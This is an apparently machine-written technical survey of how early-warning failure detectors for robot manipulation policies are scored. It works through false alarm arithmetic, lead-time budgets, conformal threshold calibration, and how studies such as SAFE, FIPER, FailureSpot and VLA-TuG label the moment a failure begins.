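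false alarms per hour = (3600 / T) · (1 − p) · f

If rollouts last 30 seconds, 5 percent of them fail, and 5 percent of the successful ones trigger a false alarm, each robot produces 5.7 false alarms per hour. With three-minute rollouts, each robot produces about one per hour. Someone supervising ten robots on the 30-second task would get a false alarm about every minute.

Whether people keep responding to alarms probably depends on how many of them are real. If the monitor detects a share d of the failures, then

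share of alarms that are true = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 5 percent of rollouts fail, and the monitor detects 80 percent of the failures and raises false alarms in 5 percent of the successes. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 fail and the monitor detects 40 of them. It also raises 47.5 false alarms, on average, in the 950 successes, so only about 46 percent of its alarms are true.

The same monitor looks far better on a test set where half the rollouts fail, because 94 percent of its alarms are then true. Failures are scarce, so researchers often prefer balanced sets like this to get enough of them for their experiments. The detection and false alarm rates may carry over to a working robot if its failed and successful rollouts resemble those in the test set, but the share of true alarms has to be recalculated with the robot's own failure rate. For a claim about early warning, d should be the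 timely share.

### How much lead a robot needs

The required lead is the sum of the delays between the moment the score crosses its threshold and the moment the intervention takes effect:

r = sensing + computation + confirmation + action

Sensing time is how long a camera image takes to reach the computer. Computation time includes running the network that produces the score and sending any messages between machines. Confirmation time applies if the monitor waits for repeated crossings before it raises an alarm. Action time is how long the robot takes to brake, or how long a person takes to notice the alarm and respond.

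Suppose sensing and computation take 0.05 seconds each, confirmation takes 0.2 and braking takes 0.3. The required lead time is then 0.6 seconds. In the cup example, the drop came 0.9 seconds after the alarm, so an automatic stop would finish before the drop but not before the slip. If a person needs 2 seconds to react and press the stop button, the required lead time rises to 2.6 seconds, and the alarm comes too late to stop the robot before either event. These figures are invented. A real time budget should use slow cases, because budgeting for the average delay would leave many interventions late.

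Which delays belong in the budget depends on how the log records time. In an offline replay, the alarm usually carries the timestamp of the camera image, so all four delays must be subtracted. On a running robot, the logged time may be when the computer issued the alarm, after sensing, computation and confirmation. In that case, only the action time must be subtracted, because subtracting the other delays would count them twice.

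Confirming an alarm can take up much of the available warning time. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an alarm requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. For one of the policies, LingBot-VLA, a frame spans ten robot steps, so the third frame comes 20 steps after the first. If the robot ran at 20 steps a second, confirmation alone would take one second.

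When the robot responds to an alarm by replanning, action chunks also limit how late a useful alarm can come. In Liu and colleagues' system, the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the policy computes a replacement. Suppose a chunk has 25 actions, and computing a new one takes as long as five actions. If the alarm comes after action 10, the robot still executes actions 11 to 15 from the old chunk, and the new plan can replace the last ten. An alarm after action 20 comes too late to change that chunk. If the computation runs over its allotted time, the system discards the replacement actions whose scheduled times have passed.

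### A precedent from falling robots

Researchers who study two-legged robots set a minimum lead time before they measure the result. Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, proposed a detector that maximises lead time while keeping false positives and false negatives within chosen limits. For Digit, a 48-kilogram humanoid, Mungai and colleagues later set a minimum lead time of 0.2 seconds, in line with what reflex-like recovery methods required in earlier work. They note that the acceptable minimum varies with the robot and the recovery method. A robot arm therefore needs its own minimum, which can be set by the same procedure.

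They pushed a simulated Digit in the back, either suddenly or with gradually increasing force, and trained a network to recognise which pushes would end in a fall. On test pushes the network had no false positives and missed no falls. Its average response time was 0.44 seconds and its average lead time 1.52 seconds, so falls came about two seconds after the push on average. The average lead time is far above the minimum, but only the full distribution would show whether every fall met it.

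These lead times look long partly because of the event chosen. Mungai and colleagues count a fall once the robot's centre of mass is below 10 percent of its starting height, when it is practically on the floor. The 1.52 seconds therefore includes time when the robot is already toppling and may be unable to recover. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) avoids this problem by also measuring how many falls the warning helps prevent. In simulation, switching to a recovery controller as soon as the alarm sounded prevented 97 percent of the falls, which is better evidence of a useful warning than any lead time.

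Safety precautions prevented both studies from taking some measurements on the real robot. Mungai and colleagues cut the motor power when Digit began to fall, and a cable on an overhead frame caught it. Because Digit never completed a fall, they could not measure lead time and reported only an average response time of 0.99 seconds. Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the recovery controller active during their hardware tests, so they could not tell which alarms were false.

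A fixed minimum lead time was useful for comparing networks when Prabhakaran and colleagues tested pushes at 16 places on the simulated robot's front, back and sides. For pushes straight at the body, the original network's false positive rate rose from 0 to 0.08, and its average lead was 1.35 seconds. Further training on side pushes brought the false positive rate back to 0 but shortened the average lead to 1.18 seconds. If the requirement is 0.2 seconds, the retrained network is better, because removing the false alarms matters more than losing 0.17 seconds of lead, though average lead alone would favor the original.

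### Thresholds that limit false alarms

An alarm threshold picked after looking at the test results can make almost any score seem useful. Conformal prediction computes it in advance from held-out rollouts, in these steps:

1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Take the highest score in each.
3. Sort these peaks and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the allowed false alarm rate.

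With 99 rollouts and an α of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. If a new successful rollout resembles the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 percent. This holds for any score, even a badly trained one. An α of 5 percent requires at least 19 rollouts, because with fewer, even the highest peak is too low to serve as the threshold.

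Taking the peak score of each rollout matters because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any timestep. If normal scores exceeded the threshold at 5 percent of timesteps, and timesteps were independent, more than 99 percent of 100-step rollouts would have a false alarm. Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 percent.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of this kind for a two-armed robot. The monitor first smooths each score over 50 samples so a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm. Smoothing also delays the alarm when danger is real, so lead times should come from the smoothed curve.

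A fixed threshold has to clear the most alarming moment of a normal rollout, which is often a grasp or another contact. It may then miss a smaller but unusual rise while the arm moves through free space. Liu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time:

threshold at time t = μ(t) + q · σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of successful rollouts' scores at time t, and q is a single number for the whole rollout. To find q, they compute the maximum number of standard deviations by which each held-out rollout's score exceeds the mean, then apply the same ranking to these numbers. If q is 3 and successful rollouts average 0.4 during the grasp with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold there is 0.7. If they average 0.1 in free space with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.16. A score of 0.3 would therefore trigger an alarm in free space but not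 during the grasp.

A time-varying threshold works best when every rollout keeps the same pace. If a robot reaches the cup two seconds late, its grasp is judged by the free-space threshold and may raise a false alarm. A falling threshold can also cross a score that has not changed, so an analyst should plot the two together before describing the crossing as a rise in danger.

Both kinds of threshold limit only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in an episode. They list failure detection, safety after a repair, and changed conditions among the things it does not cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that such a calibration cannot rule out false alarms in unfamiliar situations where the robot would succeed.

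The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected. With 19 rollouts and an α of 5 percent, the threshold is the highest peak. In about one in seven such sets, all 19 peaks are low enough that the true false alarm rate is above 10 percent. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

The requirement that new rollouts resemble the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that if old and new rollouts were shuffled together, you couldn't tell which came first. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that worn hardware, sensor drift and changes in the environment or in operator behaviour break this condition. A new version of the policy also breaks it. Taking one peak per rollout handles the problem that neighbouring timesteps are similar, but it doesn't correct for a camera that slowly shifts over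 a week.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a third of the successful rollouts used for calibration could include an unstable grasp. If the score rises during those grasps, the threshold ends up above those scores. The monitor then raises no alarm during similar grasps later, and the false alarm guarantee still holds. An analyst who wants warnings of unstable grasps has to calibrate on rollouts without them.

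### Guarantees against missed failures

The same ranking can limit missed failures if the held-out examples are failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, define a warning system as safe at level ε if it misses at most a share ε of the dangerous situations:

P(warning | situation is dangerous) ≥ 1 − ε

The method needs roughly 1/ε dangerous examples, or about 20 for a miss rate of 5 percent. The experiments, on driver warnings and robotic grasping, also measure false alarms, because a system that always warns trivially meets the definition. A worse safety score led to more false alarms in these experiments but did not raise the miss rate. Calibration makes warnings easier to trigger until nearly all the known dangers trigger one, so a low miss rate is not evidence that the underlying score is good.

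The misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues explain that a guarantee about each dangerous situation separately may satisfy a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where missing one danger could make further misses more likely. The same concern applies to a factory with fifty identical robot arms.

A warning system can meet a bound on its miss rate without giving any lead time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system that warns when the robot comes close to states that a person has marked as errors. The user sets the maximum probability that the system gives no alert when the person would have given one. The proof bounds this probability for a single error state, then extends the bound to a whole trajectory, since a trajectory without any alert also has no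 alert at its final state. An alert at the moment of the error is therefore enough to satisfy the guarantee.

Building the required lead of r seconds into the calibration closes this gap. A simple version would take each held-out failure, cut the recording off r seconds before the event, and note the highest score up to that point. A threshold below nearly all of these peaks limits the share of failures without a timely alarm. If the score contains no early information, the threshold has to be so low that most successful rollouts cross it too. An operator can then see the lack of early warning in the high false alarm rate, even if the average lead is long.

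Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, offer a guarantee of this type. The user sets the lead time and the highest acceptable rate of failures without a timely warning. They prove that the actual rate stays below this limit for any policy, provided that calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. They also train the warning function to keep false alarms low. In problems small enough to compute the lowest possible false alarm rate, the trained function came close to it. When they broke the exchangeability condition, the rate of unwarned failures worsened fairly gradually. Their larger tests simulated a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. Neither involves a gripper or an object that can slip, so it is unknown how many false alarms such a guarantee would produce in manipulation.

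## Recorded runs labelled only as success or failure

In most published tests on manipulation, researchers run a policy many times and label each recorded rollout only as a success or a failure. They then feed the recordings to a detector and measure how soon the scores of failed and successful rollouts separate. This design is popular because anyone can judge an outcome in seconds, while finding the moment of the mistake means studying each video. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *Foresight* that the start of a failure is often ambiguous in long tasks. Nearly all the scores tested this way come from failure detectors that are not safety critics.

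### How the detectors produce their scores

The detector in *SAFE* reads the features in the last layer of a VLA, just before the model turns them into actions. In the version whose score always rises, a small network adds a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so the score is at most 100 after 100 steps. Another version uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both take less than a millisecond per step, so they can run alongside the policy on a real robot.

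The most consistent score that Xu and colleagues tested needs no failed rollouts. A network learns to convert image features and joint readings from successful rollouts into random noise of a standard size. It tends to convert unfamiliar observations into larger noise, and the failure score is the square of the noise's size.

Unfamiliar observations alone cause false alarms, because policies can cope with some new situations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore built a system, FIPER, that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time. For unfamiliarity it uses the mismatch between a trained network and a fixed random one. For uncertainty, the policy generates many candidate action chunks from the same observation, and FIPER sorts the predicted gripper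 positions into bins and computes their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of candidates in a bin, and the sum runs over all occupied bins. If half the candidates approach a cup from the left and half from the right, and each group fits in one bin, the entropy is 1 bit however far apart the groups are. If the candidates spread evenly over 16 bins, the entropy is 4 bits. A split between two good plans therefore counts as much less uncertain than a wide scatter. FIPER adds up both scores over a sliding window of recent steps, so one odd image is unlikely to set off the alarm.

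Zhang and colleagues use a world model, a network that predicts, in compressed form, what the camera will show if the robot carries out its planned actions. A second network takes the predictions so far and outputs the failure score. As in *SAFE*, every step gets the rollout's label, which trains the network to give high scores early in a failed rollout, and extra weight on early detection strengthens this effect.

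*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses two signals from the policy's output actions and needs neither images nor internal features. The first signal is the disagreement between consecutive chunks of planned actions. If a policy plans 16 actions and replans after 8, the old and new chunks both cover the next 8 actions, and the signal is the mean squared difference between the two versions of those actions. The second signal is the overall size of the commands in the current chunk, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. The detector's network also receives the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit and an encoding of the task instruction.

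### How well the scores separate outcomes on real robots

The results on physical robots vary widely:

| Detector | Real-robot test | Separation of failures from successes |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 13 tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures each | AUROC 0.87 on tasks used in training, 0.64 on new tasks |
| Xu and colleagues | Towel folding and spill cleaning with two arms, 20 to 50 test rollouts per setting | Balanced accuracy about 74% |
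| Römer and colleagues | Folding a rope into a pretzel shape; pushing a chair | Balanced accuracy 85% and 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three tabletop tasks on a ReactorX arm, one on a Franka | AUROC 0.87 to 0.93 in three of four robot-and-policy pairs |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 50 percent.

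The *SAFE* hardware set is especially informative because every task has equal numbers of successes and failures, and all rollouts of a task run for the same time. A detector therefore can't improve its results by recognising the task or using the longer duration of failed attempts. SAFE's AUROC on new tasks was only 0.64, and the best rival method reached 0.60. Both figures use the highest score in each rollout, which may come after the mistake. A score that barely separates successes from failures by the end of the rollout could have given little early warning.

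The same detector did better in simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks. *SAFE* attributes this to differences in how the robots fail. In a typical failure in one simulated benchmark, the actions become unstable and the arm moves into strange positions, often out of the camera's view. Failures on the real robot were more varied, so they left no common trace in the internal features. The simulated failures may be easier to detect because their consequences are distinctive, which does not mean that the events leading up to them are distinctive too.

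Some of the hardware results rest on very few failures. When Xu and colleagues tested towel folding under ordinary conditions, the policy succeeded in 96 percent of 50 rollouts and failed in two. They put both failures in a test set of 20, so the share of failures detected could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Their overall figure of 74 percent also averages the results of whichever score performed best in each setting, which nobody would know in advance. The same kind of average was 76 percent in simulation, where they ran about 1,000 to 2,000 rollouts per setting with their main type of policy.

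Failures appear to be harder to detect in longer tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, balanced accuracy was 94 percent on tasks that took about 250 steps, 80 percent at about 1,500 steps and 78 percent at about 8,600. They picked the alarm setting that gave the best balanced accuracy, so a user who had to choose the setting beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### How early the alarms come

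The reported alarm times are hard to compare because the papers calculate the average differently. *SAFE* divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the rollout, counts a missed failure as 1, and averages over all failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues divide by the maximum allowed length and average only over the failures their system detected. Suppose ten rollouts run to the maximum length and fail, and a detector flags five of them 20 percent of the way through and misses the rest. The average alarm time is 0.6 using the *SAFE* method and 0.2 using Römer and colleagues' method.

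Römer and colleagues recognise that alarm time means little without accuracy, and they propose a measure that combines them. Each detected failure earns a credit of 1 minus its alarm time, and each missed failure earns 0. Then

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ · (average credit of failed rollouts + share of successful rollouts without an alarm)

A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout scores 0.5, because it gets full credit for the failures and none for the successes. A detector also scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm, or if it waits until the last step and is always right. A score must therefore be above 0.5 to indicate useful early warning. FIPER averaged 0.65 over five tasks, three of them in simulation, and the four rival methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.60.

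On hardware, FIPER scored 0.68 on the rope task and 0.83 on the chair task, with average alarm times of 33 and 27 percent of the maximum length, respectively. Action uncertainty alone did better on the rope, scoring 0.75 with alarms at 13 percent. In simulation, FIPER scored 0.54 for sorting blocks, 0.62 for stacking them and 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped object into place. The sorting and pushing scores are near 0.5, so they are weak evidence of early warning, even though the average alarm in both tasks came about a third of the way through.

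Much of FIPER's early warning comes from its threshold. The version with an average alarm time of 30 percent detected 91 percent of failures but also raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful rollouts, compared with nominal rates of 1 to 10 percent. It sets a separate limit for each moment, and Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover this kind of threshold. Another version also varies its threshold over time but is calibrated to limit false alarms over the whole rollout. It had an average alarm time of 47 percent, detected 72 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 16 percent of successes. The guarantee doesn't fully apply to this test either, because some of the successes came from deliberately altered scenes. The researchers also chose each method's threshold type and window length by its results across the test tasks, so the absolute figures probably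 overstate performance somewhat.

These alarm times also depend on the time limit. If a successful attempt usually takes 40 percent of the limit, an alarm at 30 percent comes when a typical successful attempt would be three-quarters finished.

Xu and colleagues instead compare the average alarm time with the average duration of a successful rollout, and their best scores usually raise alarms sooner than that. This is a sensible test of whether an alarm saves waiting time, but a weak test of whether it warns before failure. Suppose successful attempts take 20 seconds on average, and in a failed attempt the object slips at 8 seconds and the alarm sounds at 12. The alarm passes the test although it came 4 seconds after the slip.

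### Separation in the first quarter

Huang, Li and colleagues test early prediction more directly, computing AUROC from only the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. All the results come from simulation, with four policies and two collections of household or tabletop tasks. On tasks left out of training, their detector reached 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the main *SAFE* detector. The outcome of an attempt is therefore partly predictable from its first quarter, and the planned actions can be more informative than the policy's internal features.

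A detector with an AUROC in this range would still be only modestly useful as an alarm. If the scores of failed and successful rollouts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would catch about 23 percent of failures in the first quarter at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

Two versions of the *SAFE* networks in the comparison are the closest thing to a safety critic in these experiments, although they predict eventual task success rather than physical danger. They learn from temporal-difference targets, which set the target for each step partly from predictions at later steps, as a critic's Bellman equation does. In the first-quarter test, they did better than the ordinary versions in 8 comparisons and worse in 10. On new tasks, the recurrent network averaged 0.62 with either kind of training, while the simpler network averaged 0.62 with temporal-difference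 targets and 0.65 without them.

This result fits the theory, since a perfect detector of this kind and an undiscounted critic for the same failure would give the same score. Passing the outcome backwards through the rollout can make learning more efficient, but it can't add information that the inputs lack. The test gives no reason to expect critics to separate these outcomes earlier than ordinary detectors do.

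The first-quarter measure may be flawed because failed attempts can run longer than successful ones. If the recording of a successful attempt stops at step 200 and a failed one runs to a limit of 480, their first quarters last 50 and 120 steps. The failed attempt then has more chances to reach a high score, and a network that receives the elapsed time can use the difference directly. *SAFE* avoids this problem in one simulated benchmark by cutting every recording of a task to the length of the shortest.

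### What an outcome label leaves open

If a detector raises its alarm 30 percent of the way through a failed rollout, the robot may have made its mistake at 20 percent, making the alarm late, or at 50 percent, making it early. The outcome label, AUROC, average alarm time and timestep-wise accuracy are the same in both cases. More rollouts would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't show whether alarms usually come before or after the mistake. Outcome labels can show that information about the outcome is present at a given point in the rollout, but not that it was present before the mistake.

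A score can predict failure before any mistake without reflecting the robot's movements, because some tasks are harder than others. *SAFE* lists one policy's success rates on four simulated tasks as 44, 88, 79 and 43 percent, with 100 rollouts each. With the four tasks pooled, a detector that only recognised the task and output its failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.73 before the robot moved. Testing on a single new task removes this advantage, as does balancing successes and failures within each task.

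Starting positions can have the same effect within one task. Suppose half the rollouts begin with a cup near the edge of the robot's reach, where 60 percent fail, and half with the cup in the centre, where 10 percent fail. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step whenever the cup is near the edge catches 86 percent of the failures and gives false alarms in 31 percent of the successes. These rates are not far from FIPER's averages, although FIPER's alarms came later in the rollout. An operator could use the warning to move the cup before starting, but the score is high from the first step and doesn't rise after that, so it can't show when an attempt is starting to go wrong.

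Experimenters can introduce this problem when they alter a scene to produce more failures. For example, the T-pushing data that Römer and colleagues took from an earlier study include objects with altered shapes and sizes. Their unfamiliarity score, used alone, raised alarms on average 2 percent of the way through this task, but its balanced accuracy was only 55 percent. The alarms probably reflected the scene more than any error. In Xu and colleagues' hardware tests, thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every rollout that began with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, including the successes. The team notes that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures, but this can't be checked from labels that record only the outcome.

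Some of the simulated tests by Xu and colleagues provide more precise timing than their main results use. To imitate someone bumping the camera, they moved it up 10 centimetres, at step 50 in most tasks. An analyst could measure each score's response time from that known step. The published averages count from the start of the rollout, so they also include the time before the bump. Even the response time would show only when the score changed in response to the camera movement, not when the robot's grip or aim began to fail.

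*SAFE* goes beyond outcome labels in one analysis, where annotators watched the failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken control. The detector often raised an alarm before these marks, and for one policy in simulation it flagged 40 percent of the failures after only one timestep. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the alarm can reflect only the task, the opening scene or the policy's initial plan. Such an alarm may be a good forecast that the attempt will fail, but it doesn't show that the score worsened as the failure approached.

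Some marks are also late. If the robot froze or kept missing a grasp, the annotators waited a few seconds or a few more tries before marking a failure. If an attempt looked plausible but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the end. Both rules lengthen the apparent warning time. The annotators did not mark successful rollouts, although *SAFE* acknowledges that these may also contain subtle signs of failure. Without such marks, nobody can tell whether an alarm in a successful rollout was baseless or responded to a mistake from which the robot recovered.

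The examples in these papers mostly show detection at or after the failure. In two real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm sounds after the policy has frozen or after an object has slipped out of the gripper. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the score jumps when the gripper loses the square and when two arms drop a hammer between them. As Xu and colleagues argue, this match is evidence that the score follows real physical events, but for early warning the score would have to rise while the gripper still held the object.

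Sentinel, a system that Agia and colleagues published in 2024, shows that a monitor can detect failures well but give little warning of them. One part measures how much the policy's plans disagree from one chunk to the next and adds up the disagreement over the whole rollout. The other part asks a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues write that vision-language monitors "only raise alarms after errors manifest". They also compared the running total with their sliding window. The total could improve accuracy, but its alarms came much later, and it worked best on tasks where failed attempts lasted much longer than successful ones. They concluded that it detected failures mainly by their length. When Xu and colleagues reproduced the disagreement monitor in simulation, in nearly all settings its average alarm came after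 a successful attempt would have finished.

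## Recorded runs in which the moment of failure is marked

Four studies from 2026 mark a failure time in each failed rollout, so their results can show whether an alarm came before the mistake or after it. All four test failure detectors, not safety critics, and most of their rollouts come from simulation. They use different rules to mark the failure, so an alarm that counts as late under one rule can count as early under another.

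### Four rules for marking a failure

The annotators for *FailureSpot* watched each video frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for example by missing the object, freezing or moving aimlessly. If the robot recovered and finished the task, they also marked the recovery, so a successful rollout can contain a stretch of failure.

Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, a Google model that interprets video and text, to mark failure times. Gemini first estimated the failure time from the whole video, then picked a single frame from a slowed clip around that time. The frame should show the earliest point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent. For stuck or slow robots, the labeling rule follows *SAFE*, so a plausible attempt that runs out of time is marked as failing at the end of the rollout. The labels cost about one cent per failed rollout.

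*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) marks the moment of failure with a program that reads object positions from the simulator. The program records a failure when the gripper closes near the wrong object, when a held object falls, or when the distance to the target has hardly shrunk over 25 steps. If none of these events occurs in a failed rollout, the time limit becomes the failure time.

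*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* derives the onset of failure partly from successful rollouts. It divides a task into phases, such as having grasped the bowl, and finds the first phase that a failed rollout never reaches. The onset is the step by which 90 percent of successful rollouts had reached that phase, or the last time the robot dropped the object, whichever is earlier.

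Suppose a robot misses its grasp on a bowl at 3.0 seconds and keeps trying until the time limit at 25 seconds. The robot takes 20 steps a second, and in 90 percent of successful rollouts it has grasped the bowl by 5.0 seconds. An alarm sounds at 4.0 seconds.

| Rule | Failure time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First clear deviation, marked by a person | 3.0 s | −1.0 s |
| First apparent mistake, marked by Gemini | 3.0 s | −1.0 s |
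| Simulator event, if 25 steps without progress count | 4.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Simulator event, if no event fires | 25 s | 21 s |
| Phase deadline from successful rollouts | 5.0 s | 1.0 s |

None of the four papers reports how closely two annotators agree on when a failure begins. Mahato and Ren call their event times unaudited. For the sparse-feature monitor, a person checked the automatic labels on 30 robot demonstrations and found no errors, but those labels describe states such as a grasped object, not the moment an attempt went wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues train and test on failure times marked by Gemini, so if Gemini tends to mark failures late, some late alarms would count as early and the test would not reveal the error.

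### When the time limit counts as the failure

Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, on five simulated LIBERO tasks, with 100 rollouts in each condition. A black rectangle over part of the camera image cut its success rate from 57 to 17 percent. At every step they recorded the activity at one point in the network. They fitted a logistic probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. The probe converts a weighted sum of the recorded values into a score between 0 and 1.

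The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for ranking the steps of failed rollouts with the rectangle. A rival score, which measured how much the policy's actions varied when the image shifted slightly, reached 0.496, about chance. But the probe's AUPRC was only 0.352. The test counts only the failure step and the 15 steps before it as positive, and the study's weakest monitors have AUPRCs of about 0.034, which suggests that roughly 3 percent of steps are positive. With so few positives, false alarms on even a small share of the other steps can outnumber the correct alarms.

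Using the time limit as the failure time makes this ranking easier. In a rollout without an event, the positive steps are the last 16, so a score that rises with elapsed time would rank them perfectly. Suppose every failed rollout lasts 500 steps and has no event, and all earlier steps count as negative. A score that only separates the last 45 steps from the rest would have an AUROC of 0.970 and an AUPRC of 0.356, almost exactly the probe's results. A score can therefore come this close to the published figures without detecting drops or missed grasps. This doesn't prove that the probe tracks elapsed time, since some failures did have events. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be reading task progress.

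The test rollouts also closely resemble the training rollouts, because both use the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The most informative check replaced the rectangle with a shifted camera image and kept the probe unchanged, and the AUROC fell to 0.689 and the AUPRC to 0.062. This check also reused the training starting states. A third change, to the image's colours, could not test the probe because none of its 100 rollouts failed. This is strange, given that 43 of the 100 rollouts with normal images failed.

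The appendix reports lead times, but only for rollouts in which a warning changed the robot's behaviour. When the robot responded with a dummy action or repeated its previous action, the lead times ranged from 164 to 444 steps. A lead of 444 steps requires a failure time after step 444, which fits a rule that often uses the time limit as the failure time. All these leads are much longer than the 20-step window the probe had learned to recognise. In one version the best probe gave about ten warnings per rollout, which makes a long lead likely by chance. When the robot stopped at the first warning, the study set the lead time to zero.

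With normal camera images, the best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 of the rollouts failed. However, Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold on the same rollouts, so new rollouts could produce more warnings. They reasonably describe their result as retrospective separability. The study shows that the network's activity differs near the marked times, but not that anyone could have used the difference to prevent a failure.

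### What a score for each moment measures

*FailureSpot* avoids the time-limit problem by having people mark the moment of failure. It uses 500 simulated rollouts from each of three policies, of which 93, 193 and 231 failed. Its detector first learns from rough labels computed from features of the policy's planned actions, such as sudden changes between one plan and the next. People then label only the rollouts about which the detector is most uncertain, at most 23 per policy, and the detector trains again on those labels.

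Much of the accuracy comes from the human labels. For π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the simpler of the two networks had an AUROC of 0.31 on new tasks when trained on the rough labels alone, worse than guessing. With the human labels, it reached 0.91. These figures measure how well a detector ranks individual moments, not whole rollouts. On new tasks, the best *SAFE* detector scored 0.77 for π0. For π0-FAST, a related policy, FailureSpot scored 0.86 and *SAFE* 0.82. For OpenVLA, *SAFE* was slightly ahead, at 0.68 to 0.67.

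The labels count every step from the onset of failure to the end of a failed rollout as a failure, so a late detector can still score very well, mostly by recognising that the robot has already failed. If a 500-step rollout begins to fail at step 200 and the detector's score jumps from low to high at step 250, the AUROC is 0.92, slightly better than FailureSpot's result for π0. Yet the alarm came 50 steps late, which is 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second.

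The FailureSpot paper shows the gap between alarm and onset only in plots. In two example rollouts, the *SAFE* alarm comes too early in one and too late in the other. FailureSpot's alarms come shortly before the marked onset in two π0 rollouts. The paper also compares average alarm and onset times, but it doesn't give the gap in steps or seconds. That comparison uses whichever of 15 alarm settings was most accurate on the test tasks, which an operator would not know in advance. The results are therefore evidence that FailureSpot recognizes failing moments better, but they don't show how many failures had an alarm before onset.

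### Training on the steps before the failure

Podolinsky and colleagues' detector, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that reads a VLA's internal features. Two policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, produced 3,180 simulated rollouts on 228 tasks. About half failed. The recorded failure time was the time limit in fewer than 3 percent of the failures, so a detector that tracks only elapsed time can benefit from the limit much less than in Mahato and Ren's test.

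The measure is the area under a curve that plots the rate of early detections (alarms at or before the mark) against the rate of false alarms, up to a false alarm rate of 40 percent. A perfect detector scores 100. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random in their first step would score 20, because its early detection rate would always equal its false alarm rate.

The researchers trained the same network with four ways of labelling a failed rollout. In all of them, every step of a successful rollout counts as normal. LIBERO-X, the larger of the two simulated collections, gives the clearest comparison:

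| Labelling scheme | More than 2.4 s before failure | Last 2.4 s before failure | After failure | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failing | failing | left out | 42 |
| Onset | normal | failing | left out | 34 |
| Trajectory, as in *SAFE* | failing | failing | failing | 30 |
| Post-onset | normal | failing | failing | 24 |

The pre-onset and trajectory schemes differ only in how they treat the steps after the failure, and leaving those steps out raised the score from 30 to 42. This is probably because the steps after a failure are numerous and easy to recognise. The most common failure in LIBERO-X is acting on the wrong object, which happens 5.8 seconds into the rollout on average. If such a rollout continues to a 60-second limit, about 90 percent of its steps come after the mistake. A network trained on the whole rollout can therefore do well by recognising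 failures that have already happened, without learning what leads to them.

The advantage was not clear in LIBERO-10, the smaller collection, where the differences between schemes on new tasks were mostly within the variation between repeated tests. For π0.5, the trajectory scheme did slightly better than the pre-onset scheme.

The comparison between the pre-onset and onset schemes is harder to interpret. The onset scheme labels a failed rollout as normal until shortly before the mistake, so it more closely matches a warning that danger is approaching. The pre-onset scheme, which labels even the first step as failing, scored higher, but the measure also gives full credit for an alarm at the first step, for example when the robot heads for the wrong object from the start.

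### Early detection at the same false alarm rate

On new tasks, VLA-TuG was above the guessing level of 20 in every simulated test, though not always better than *SAFE*:

| Simulated test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | *SAFE* (recurrent), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75 | 48 | 35 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71 | 47 | 51 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67 | 47 | 41 |
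| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68 | 39 | 30 |

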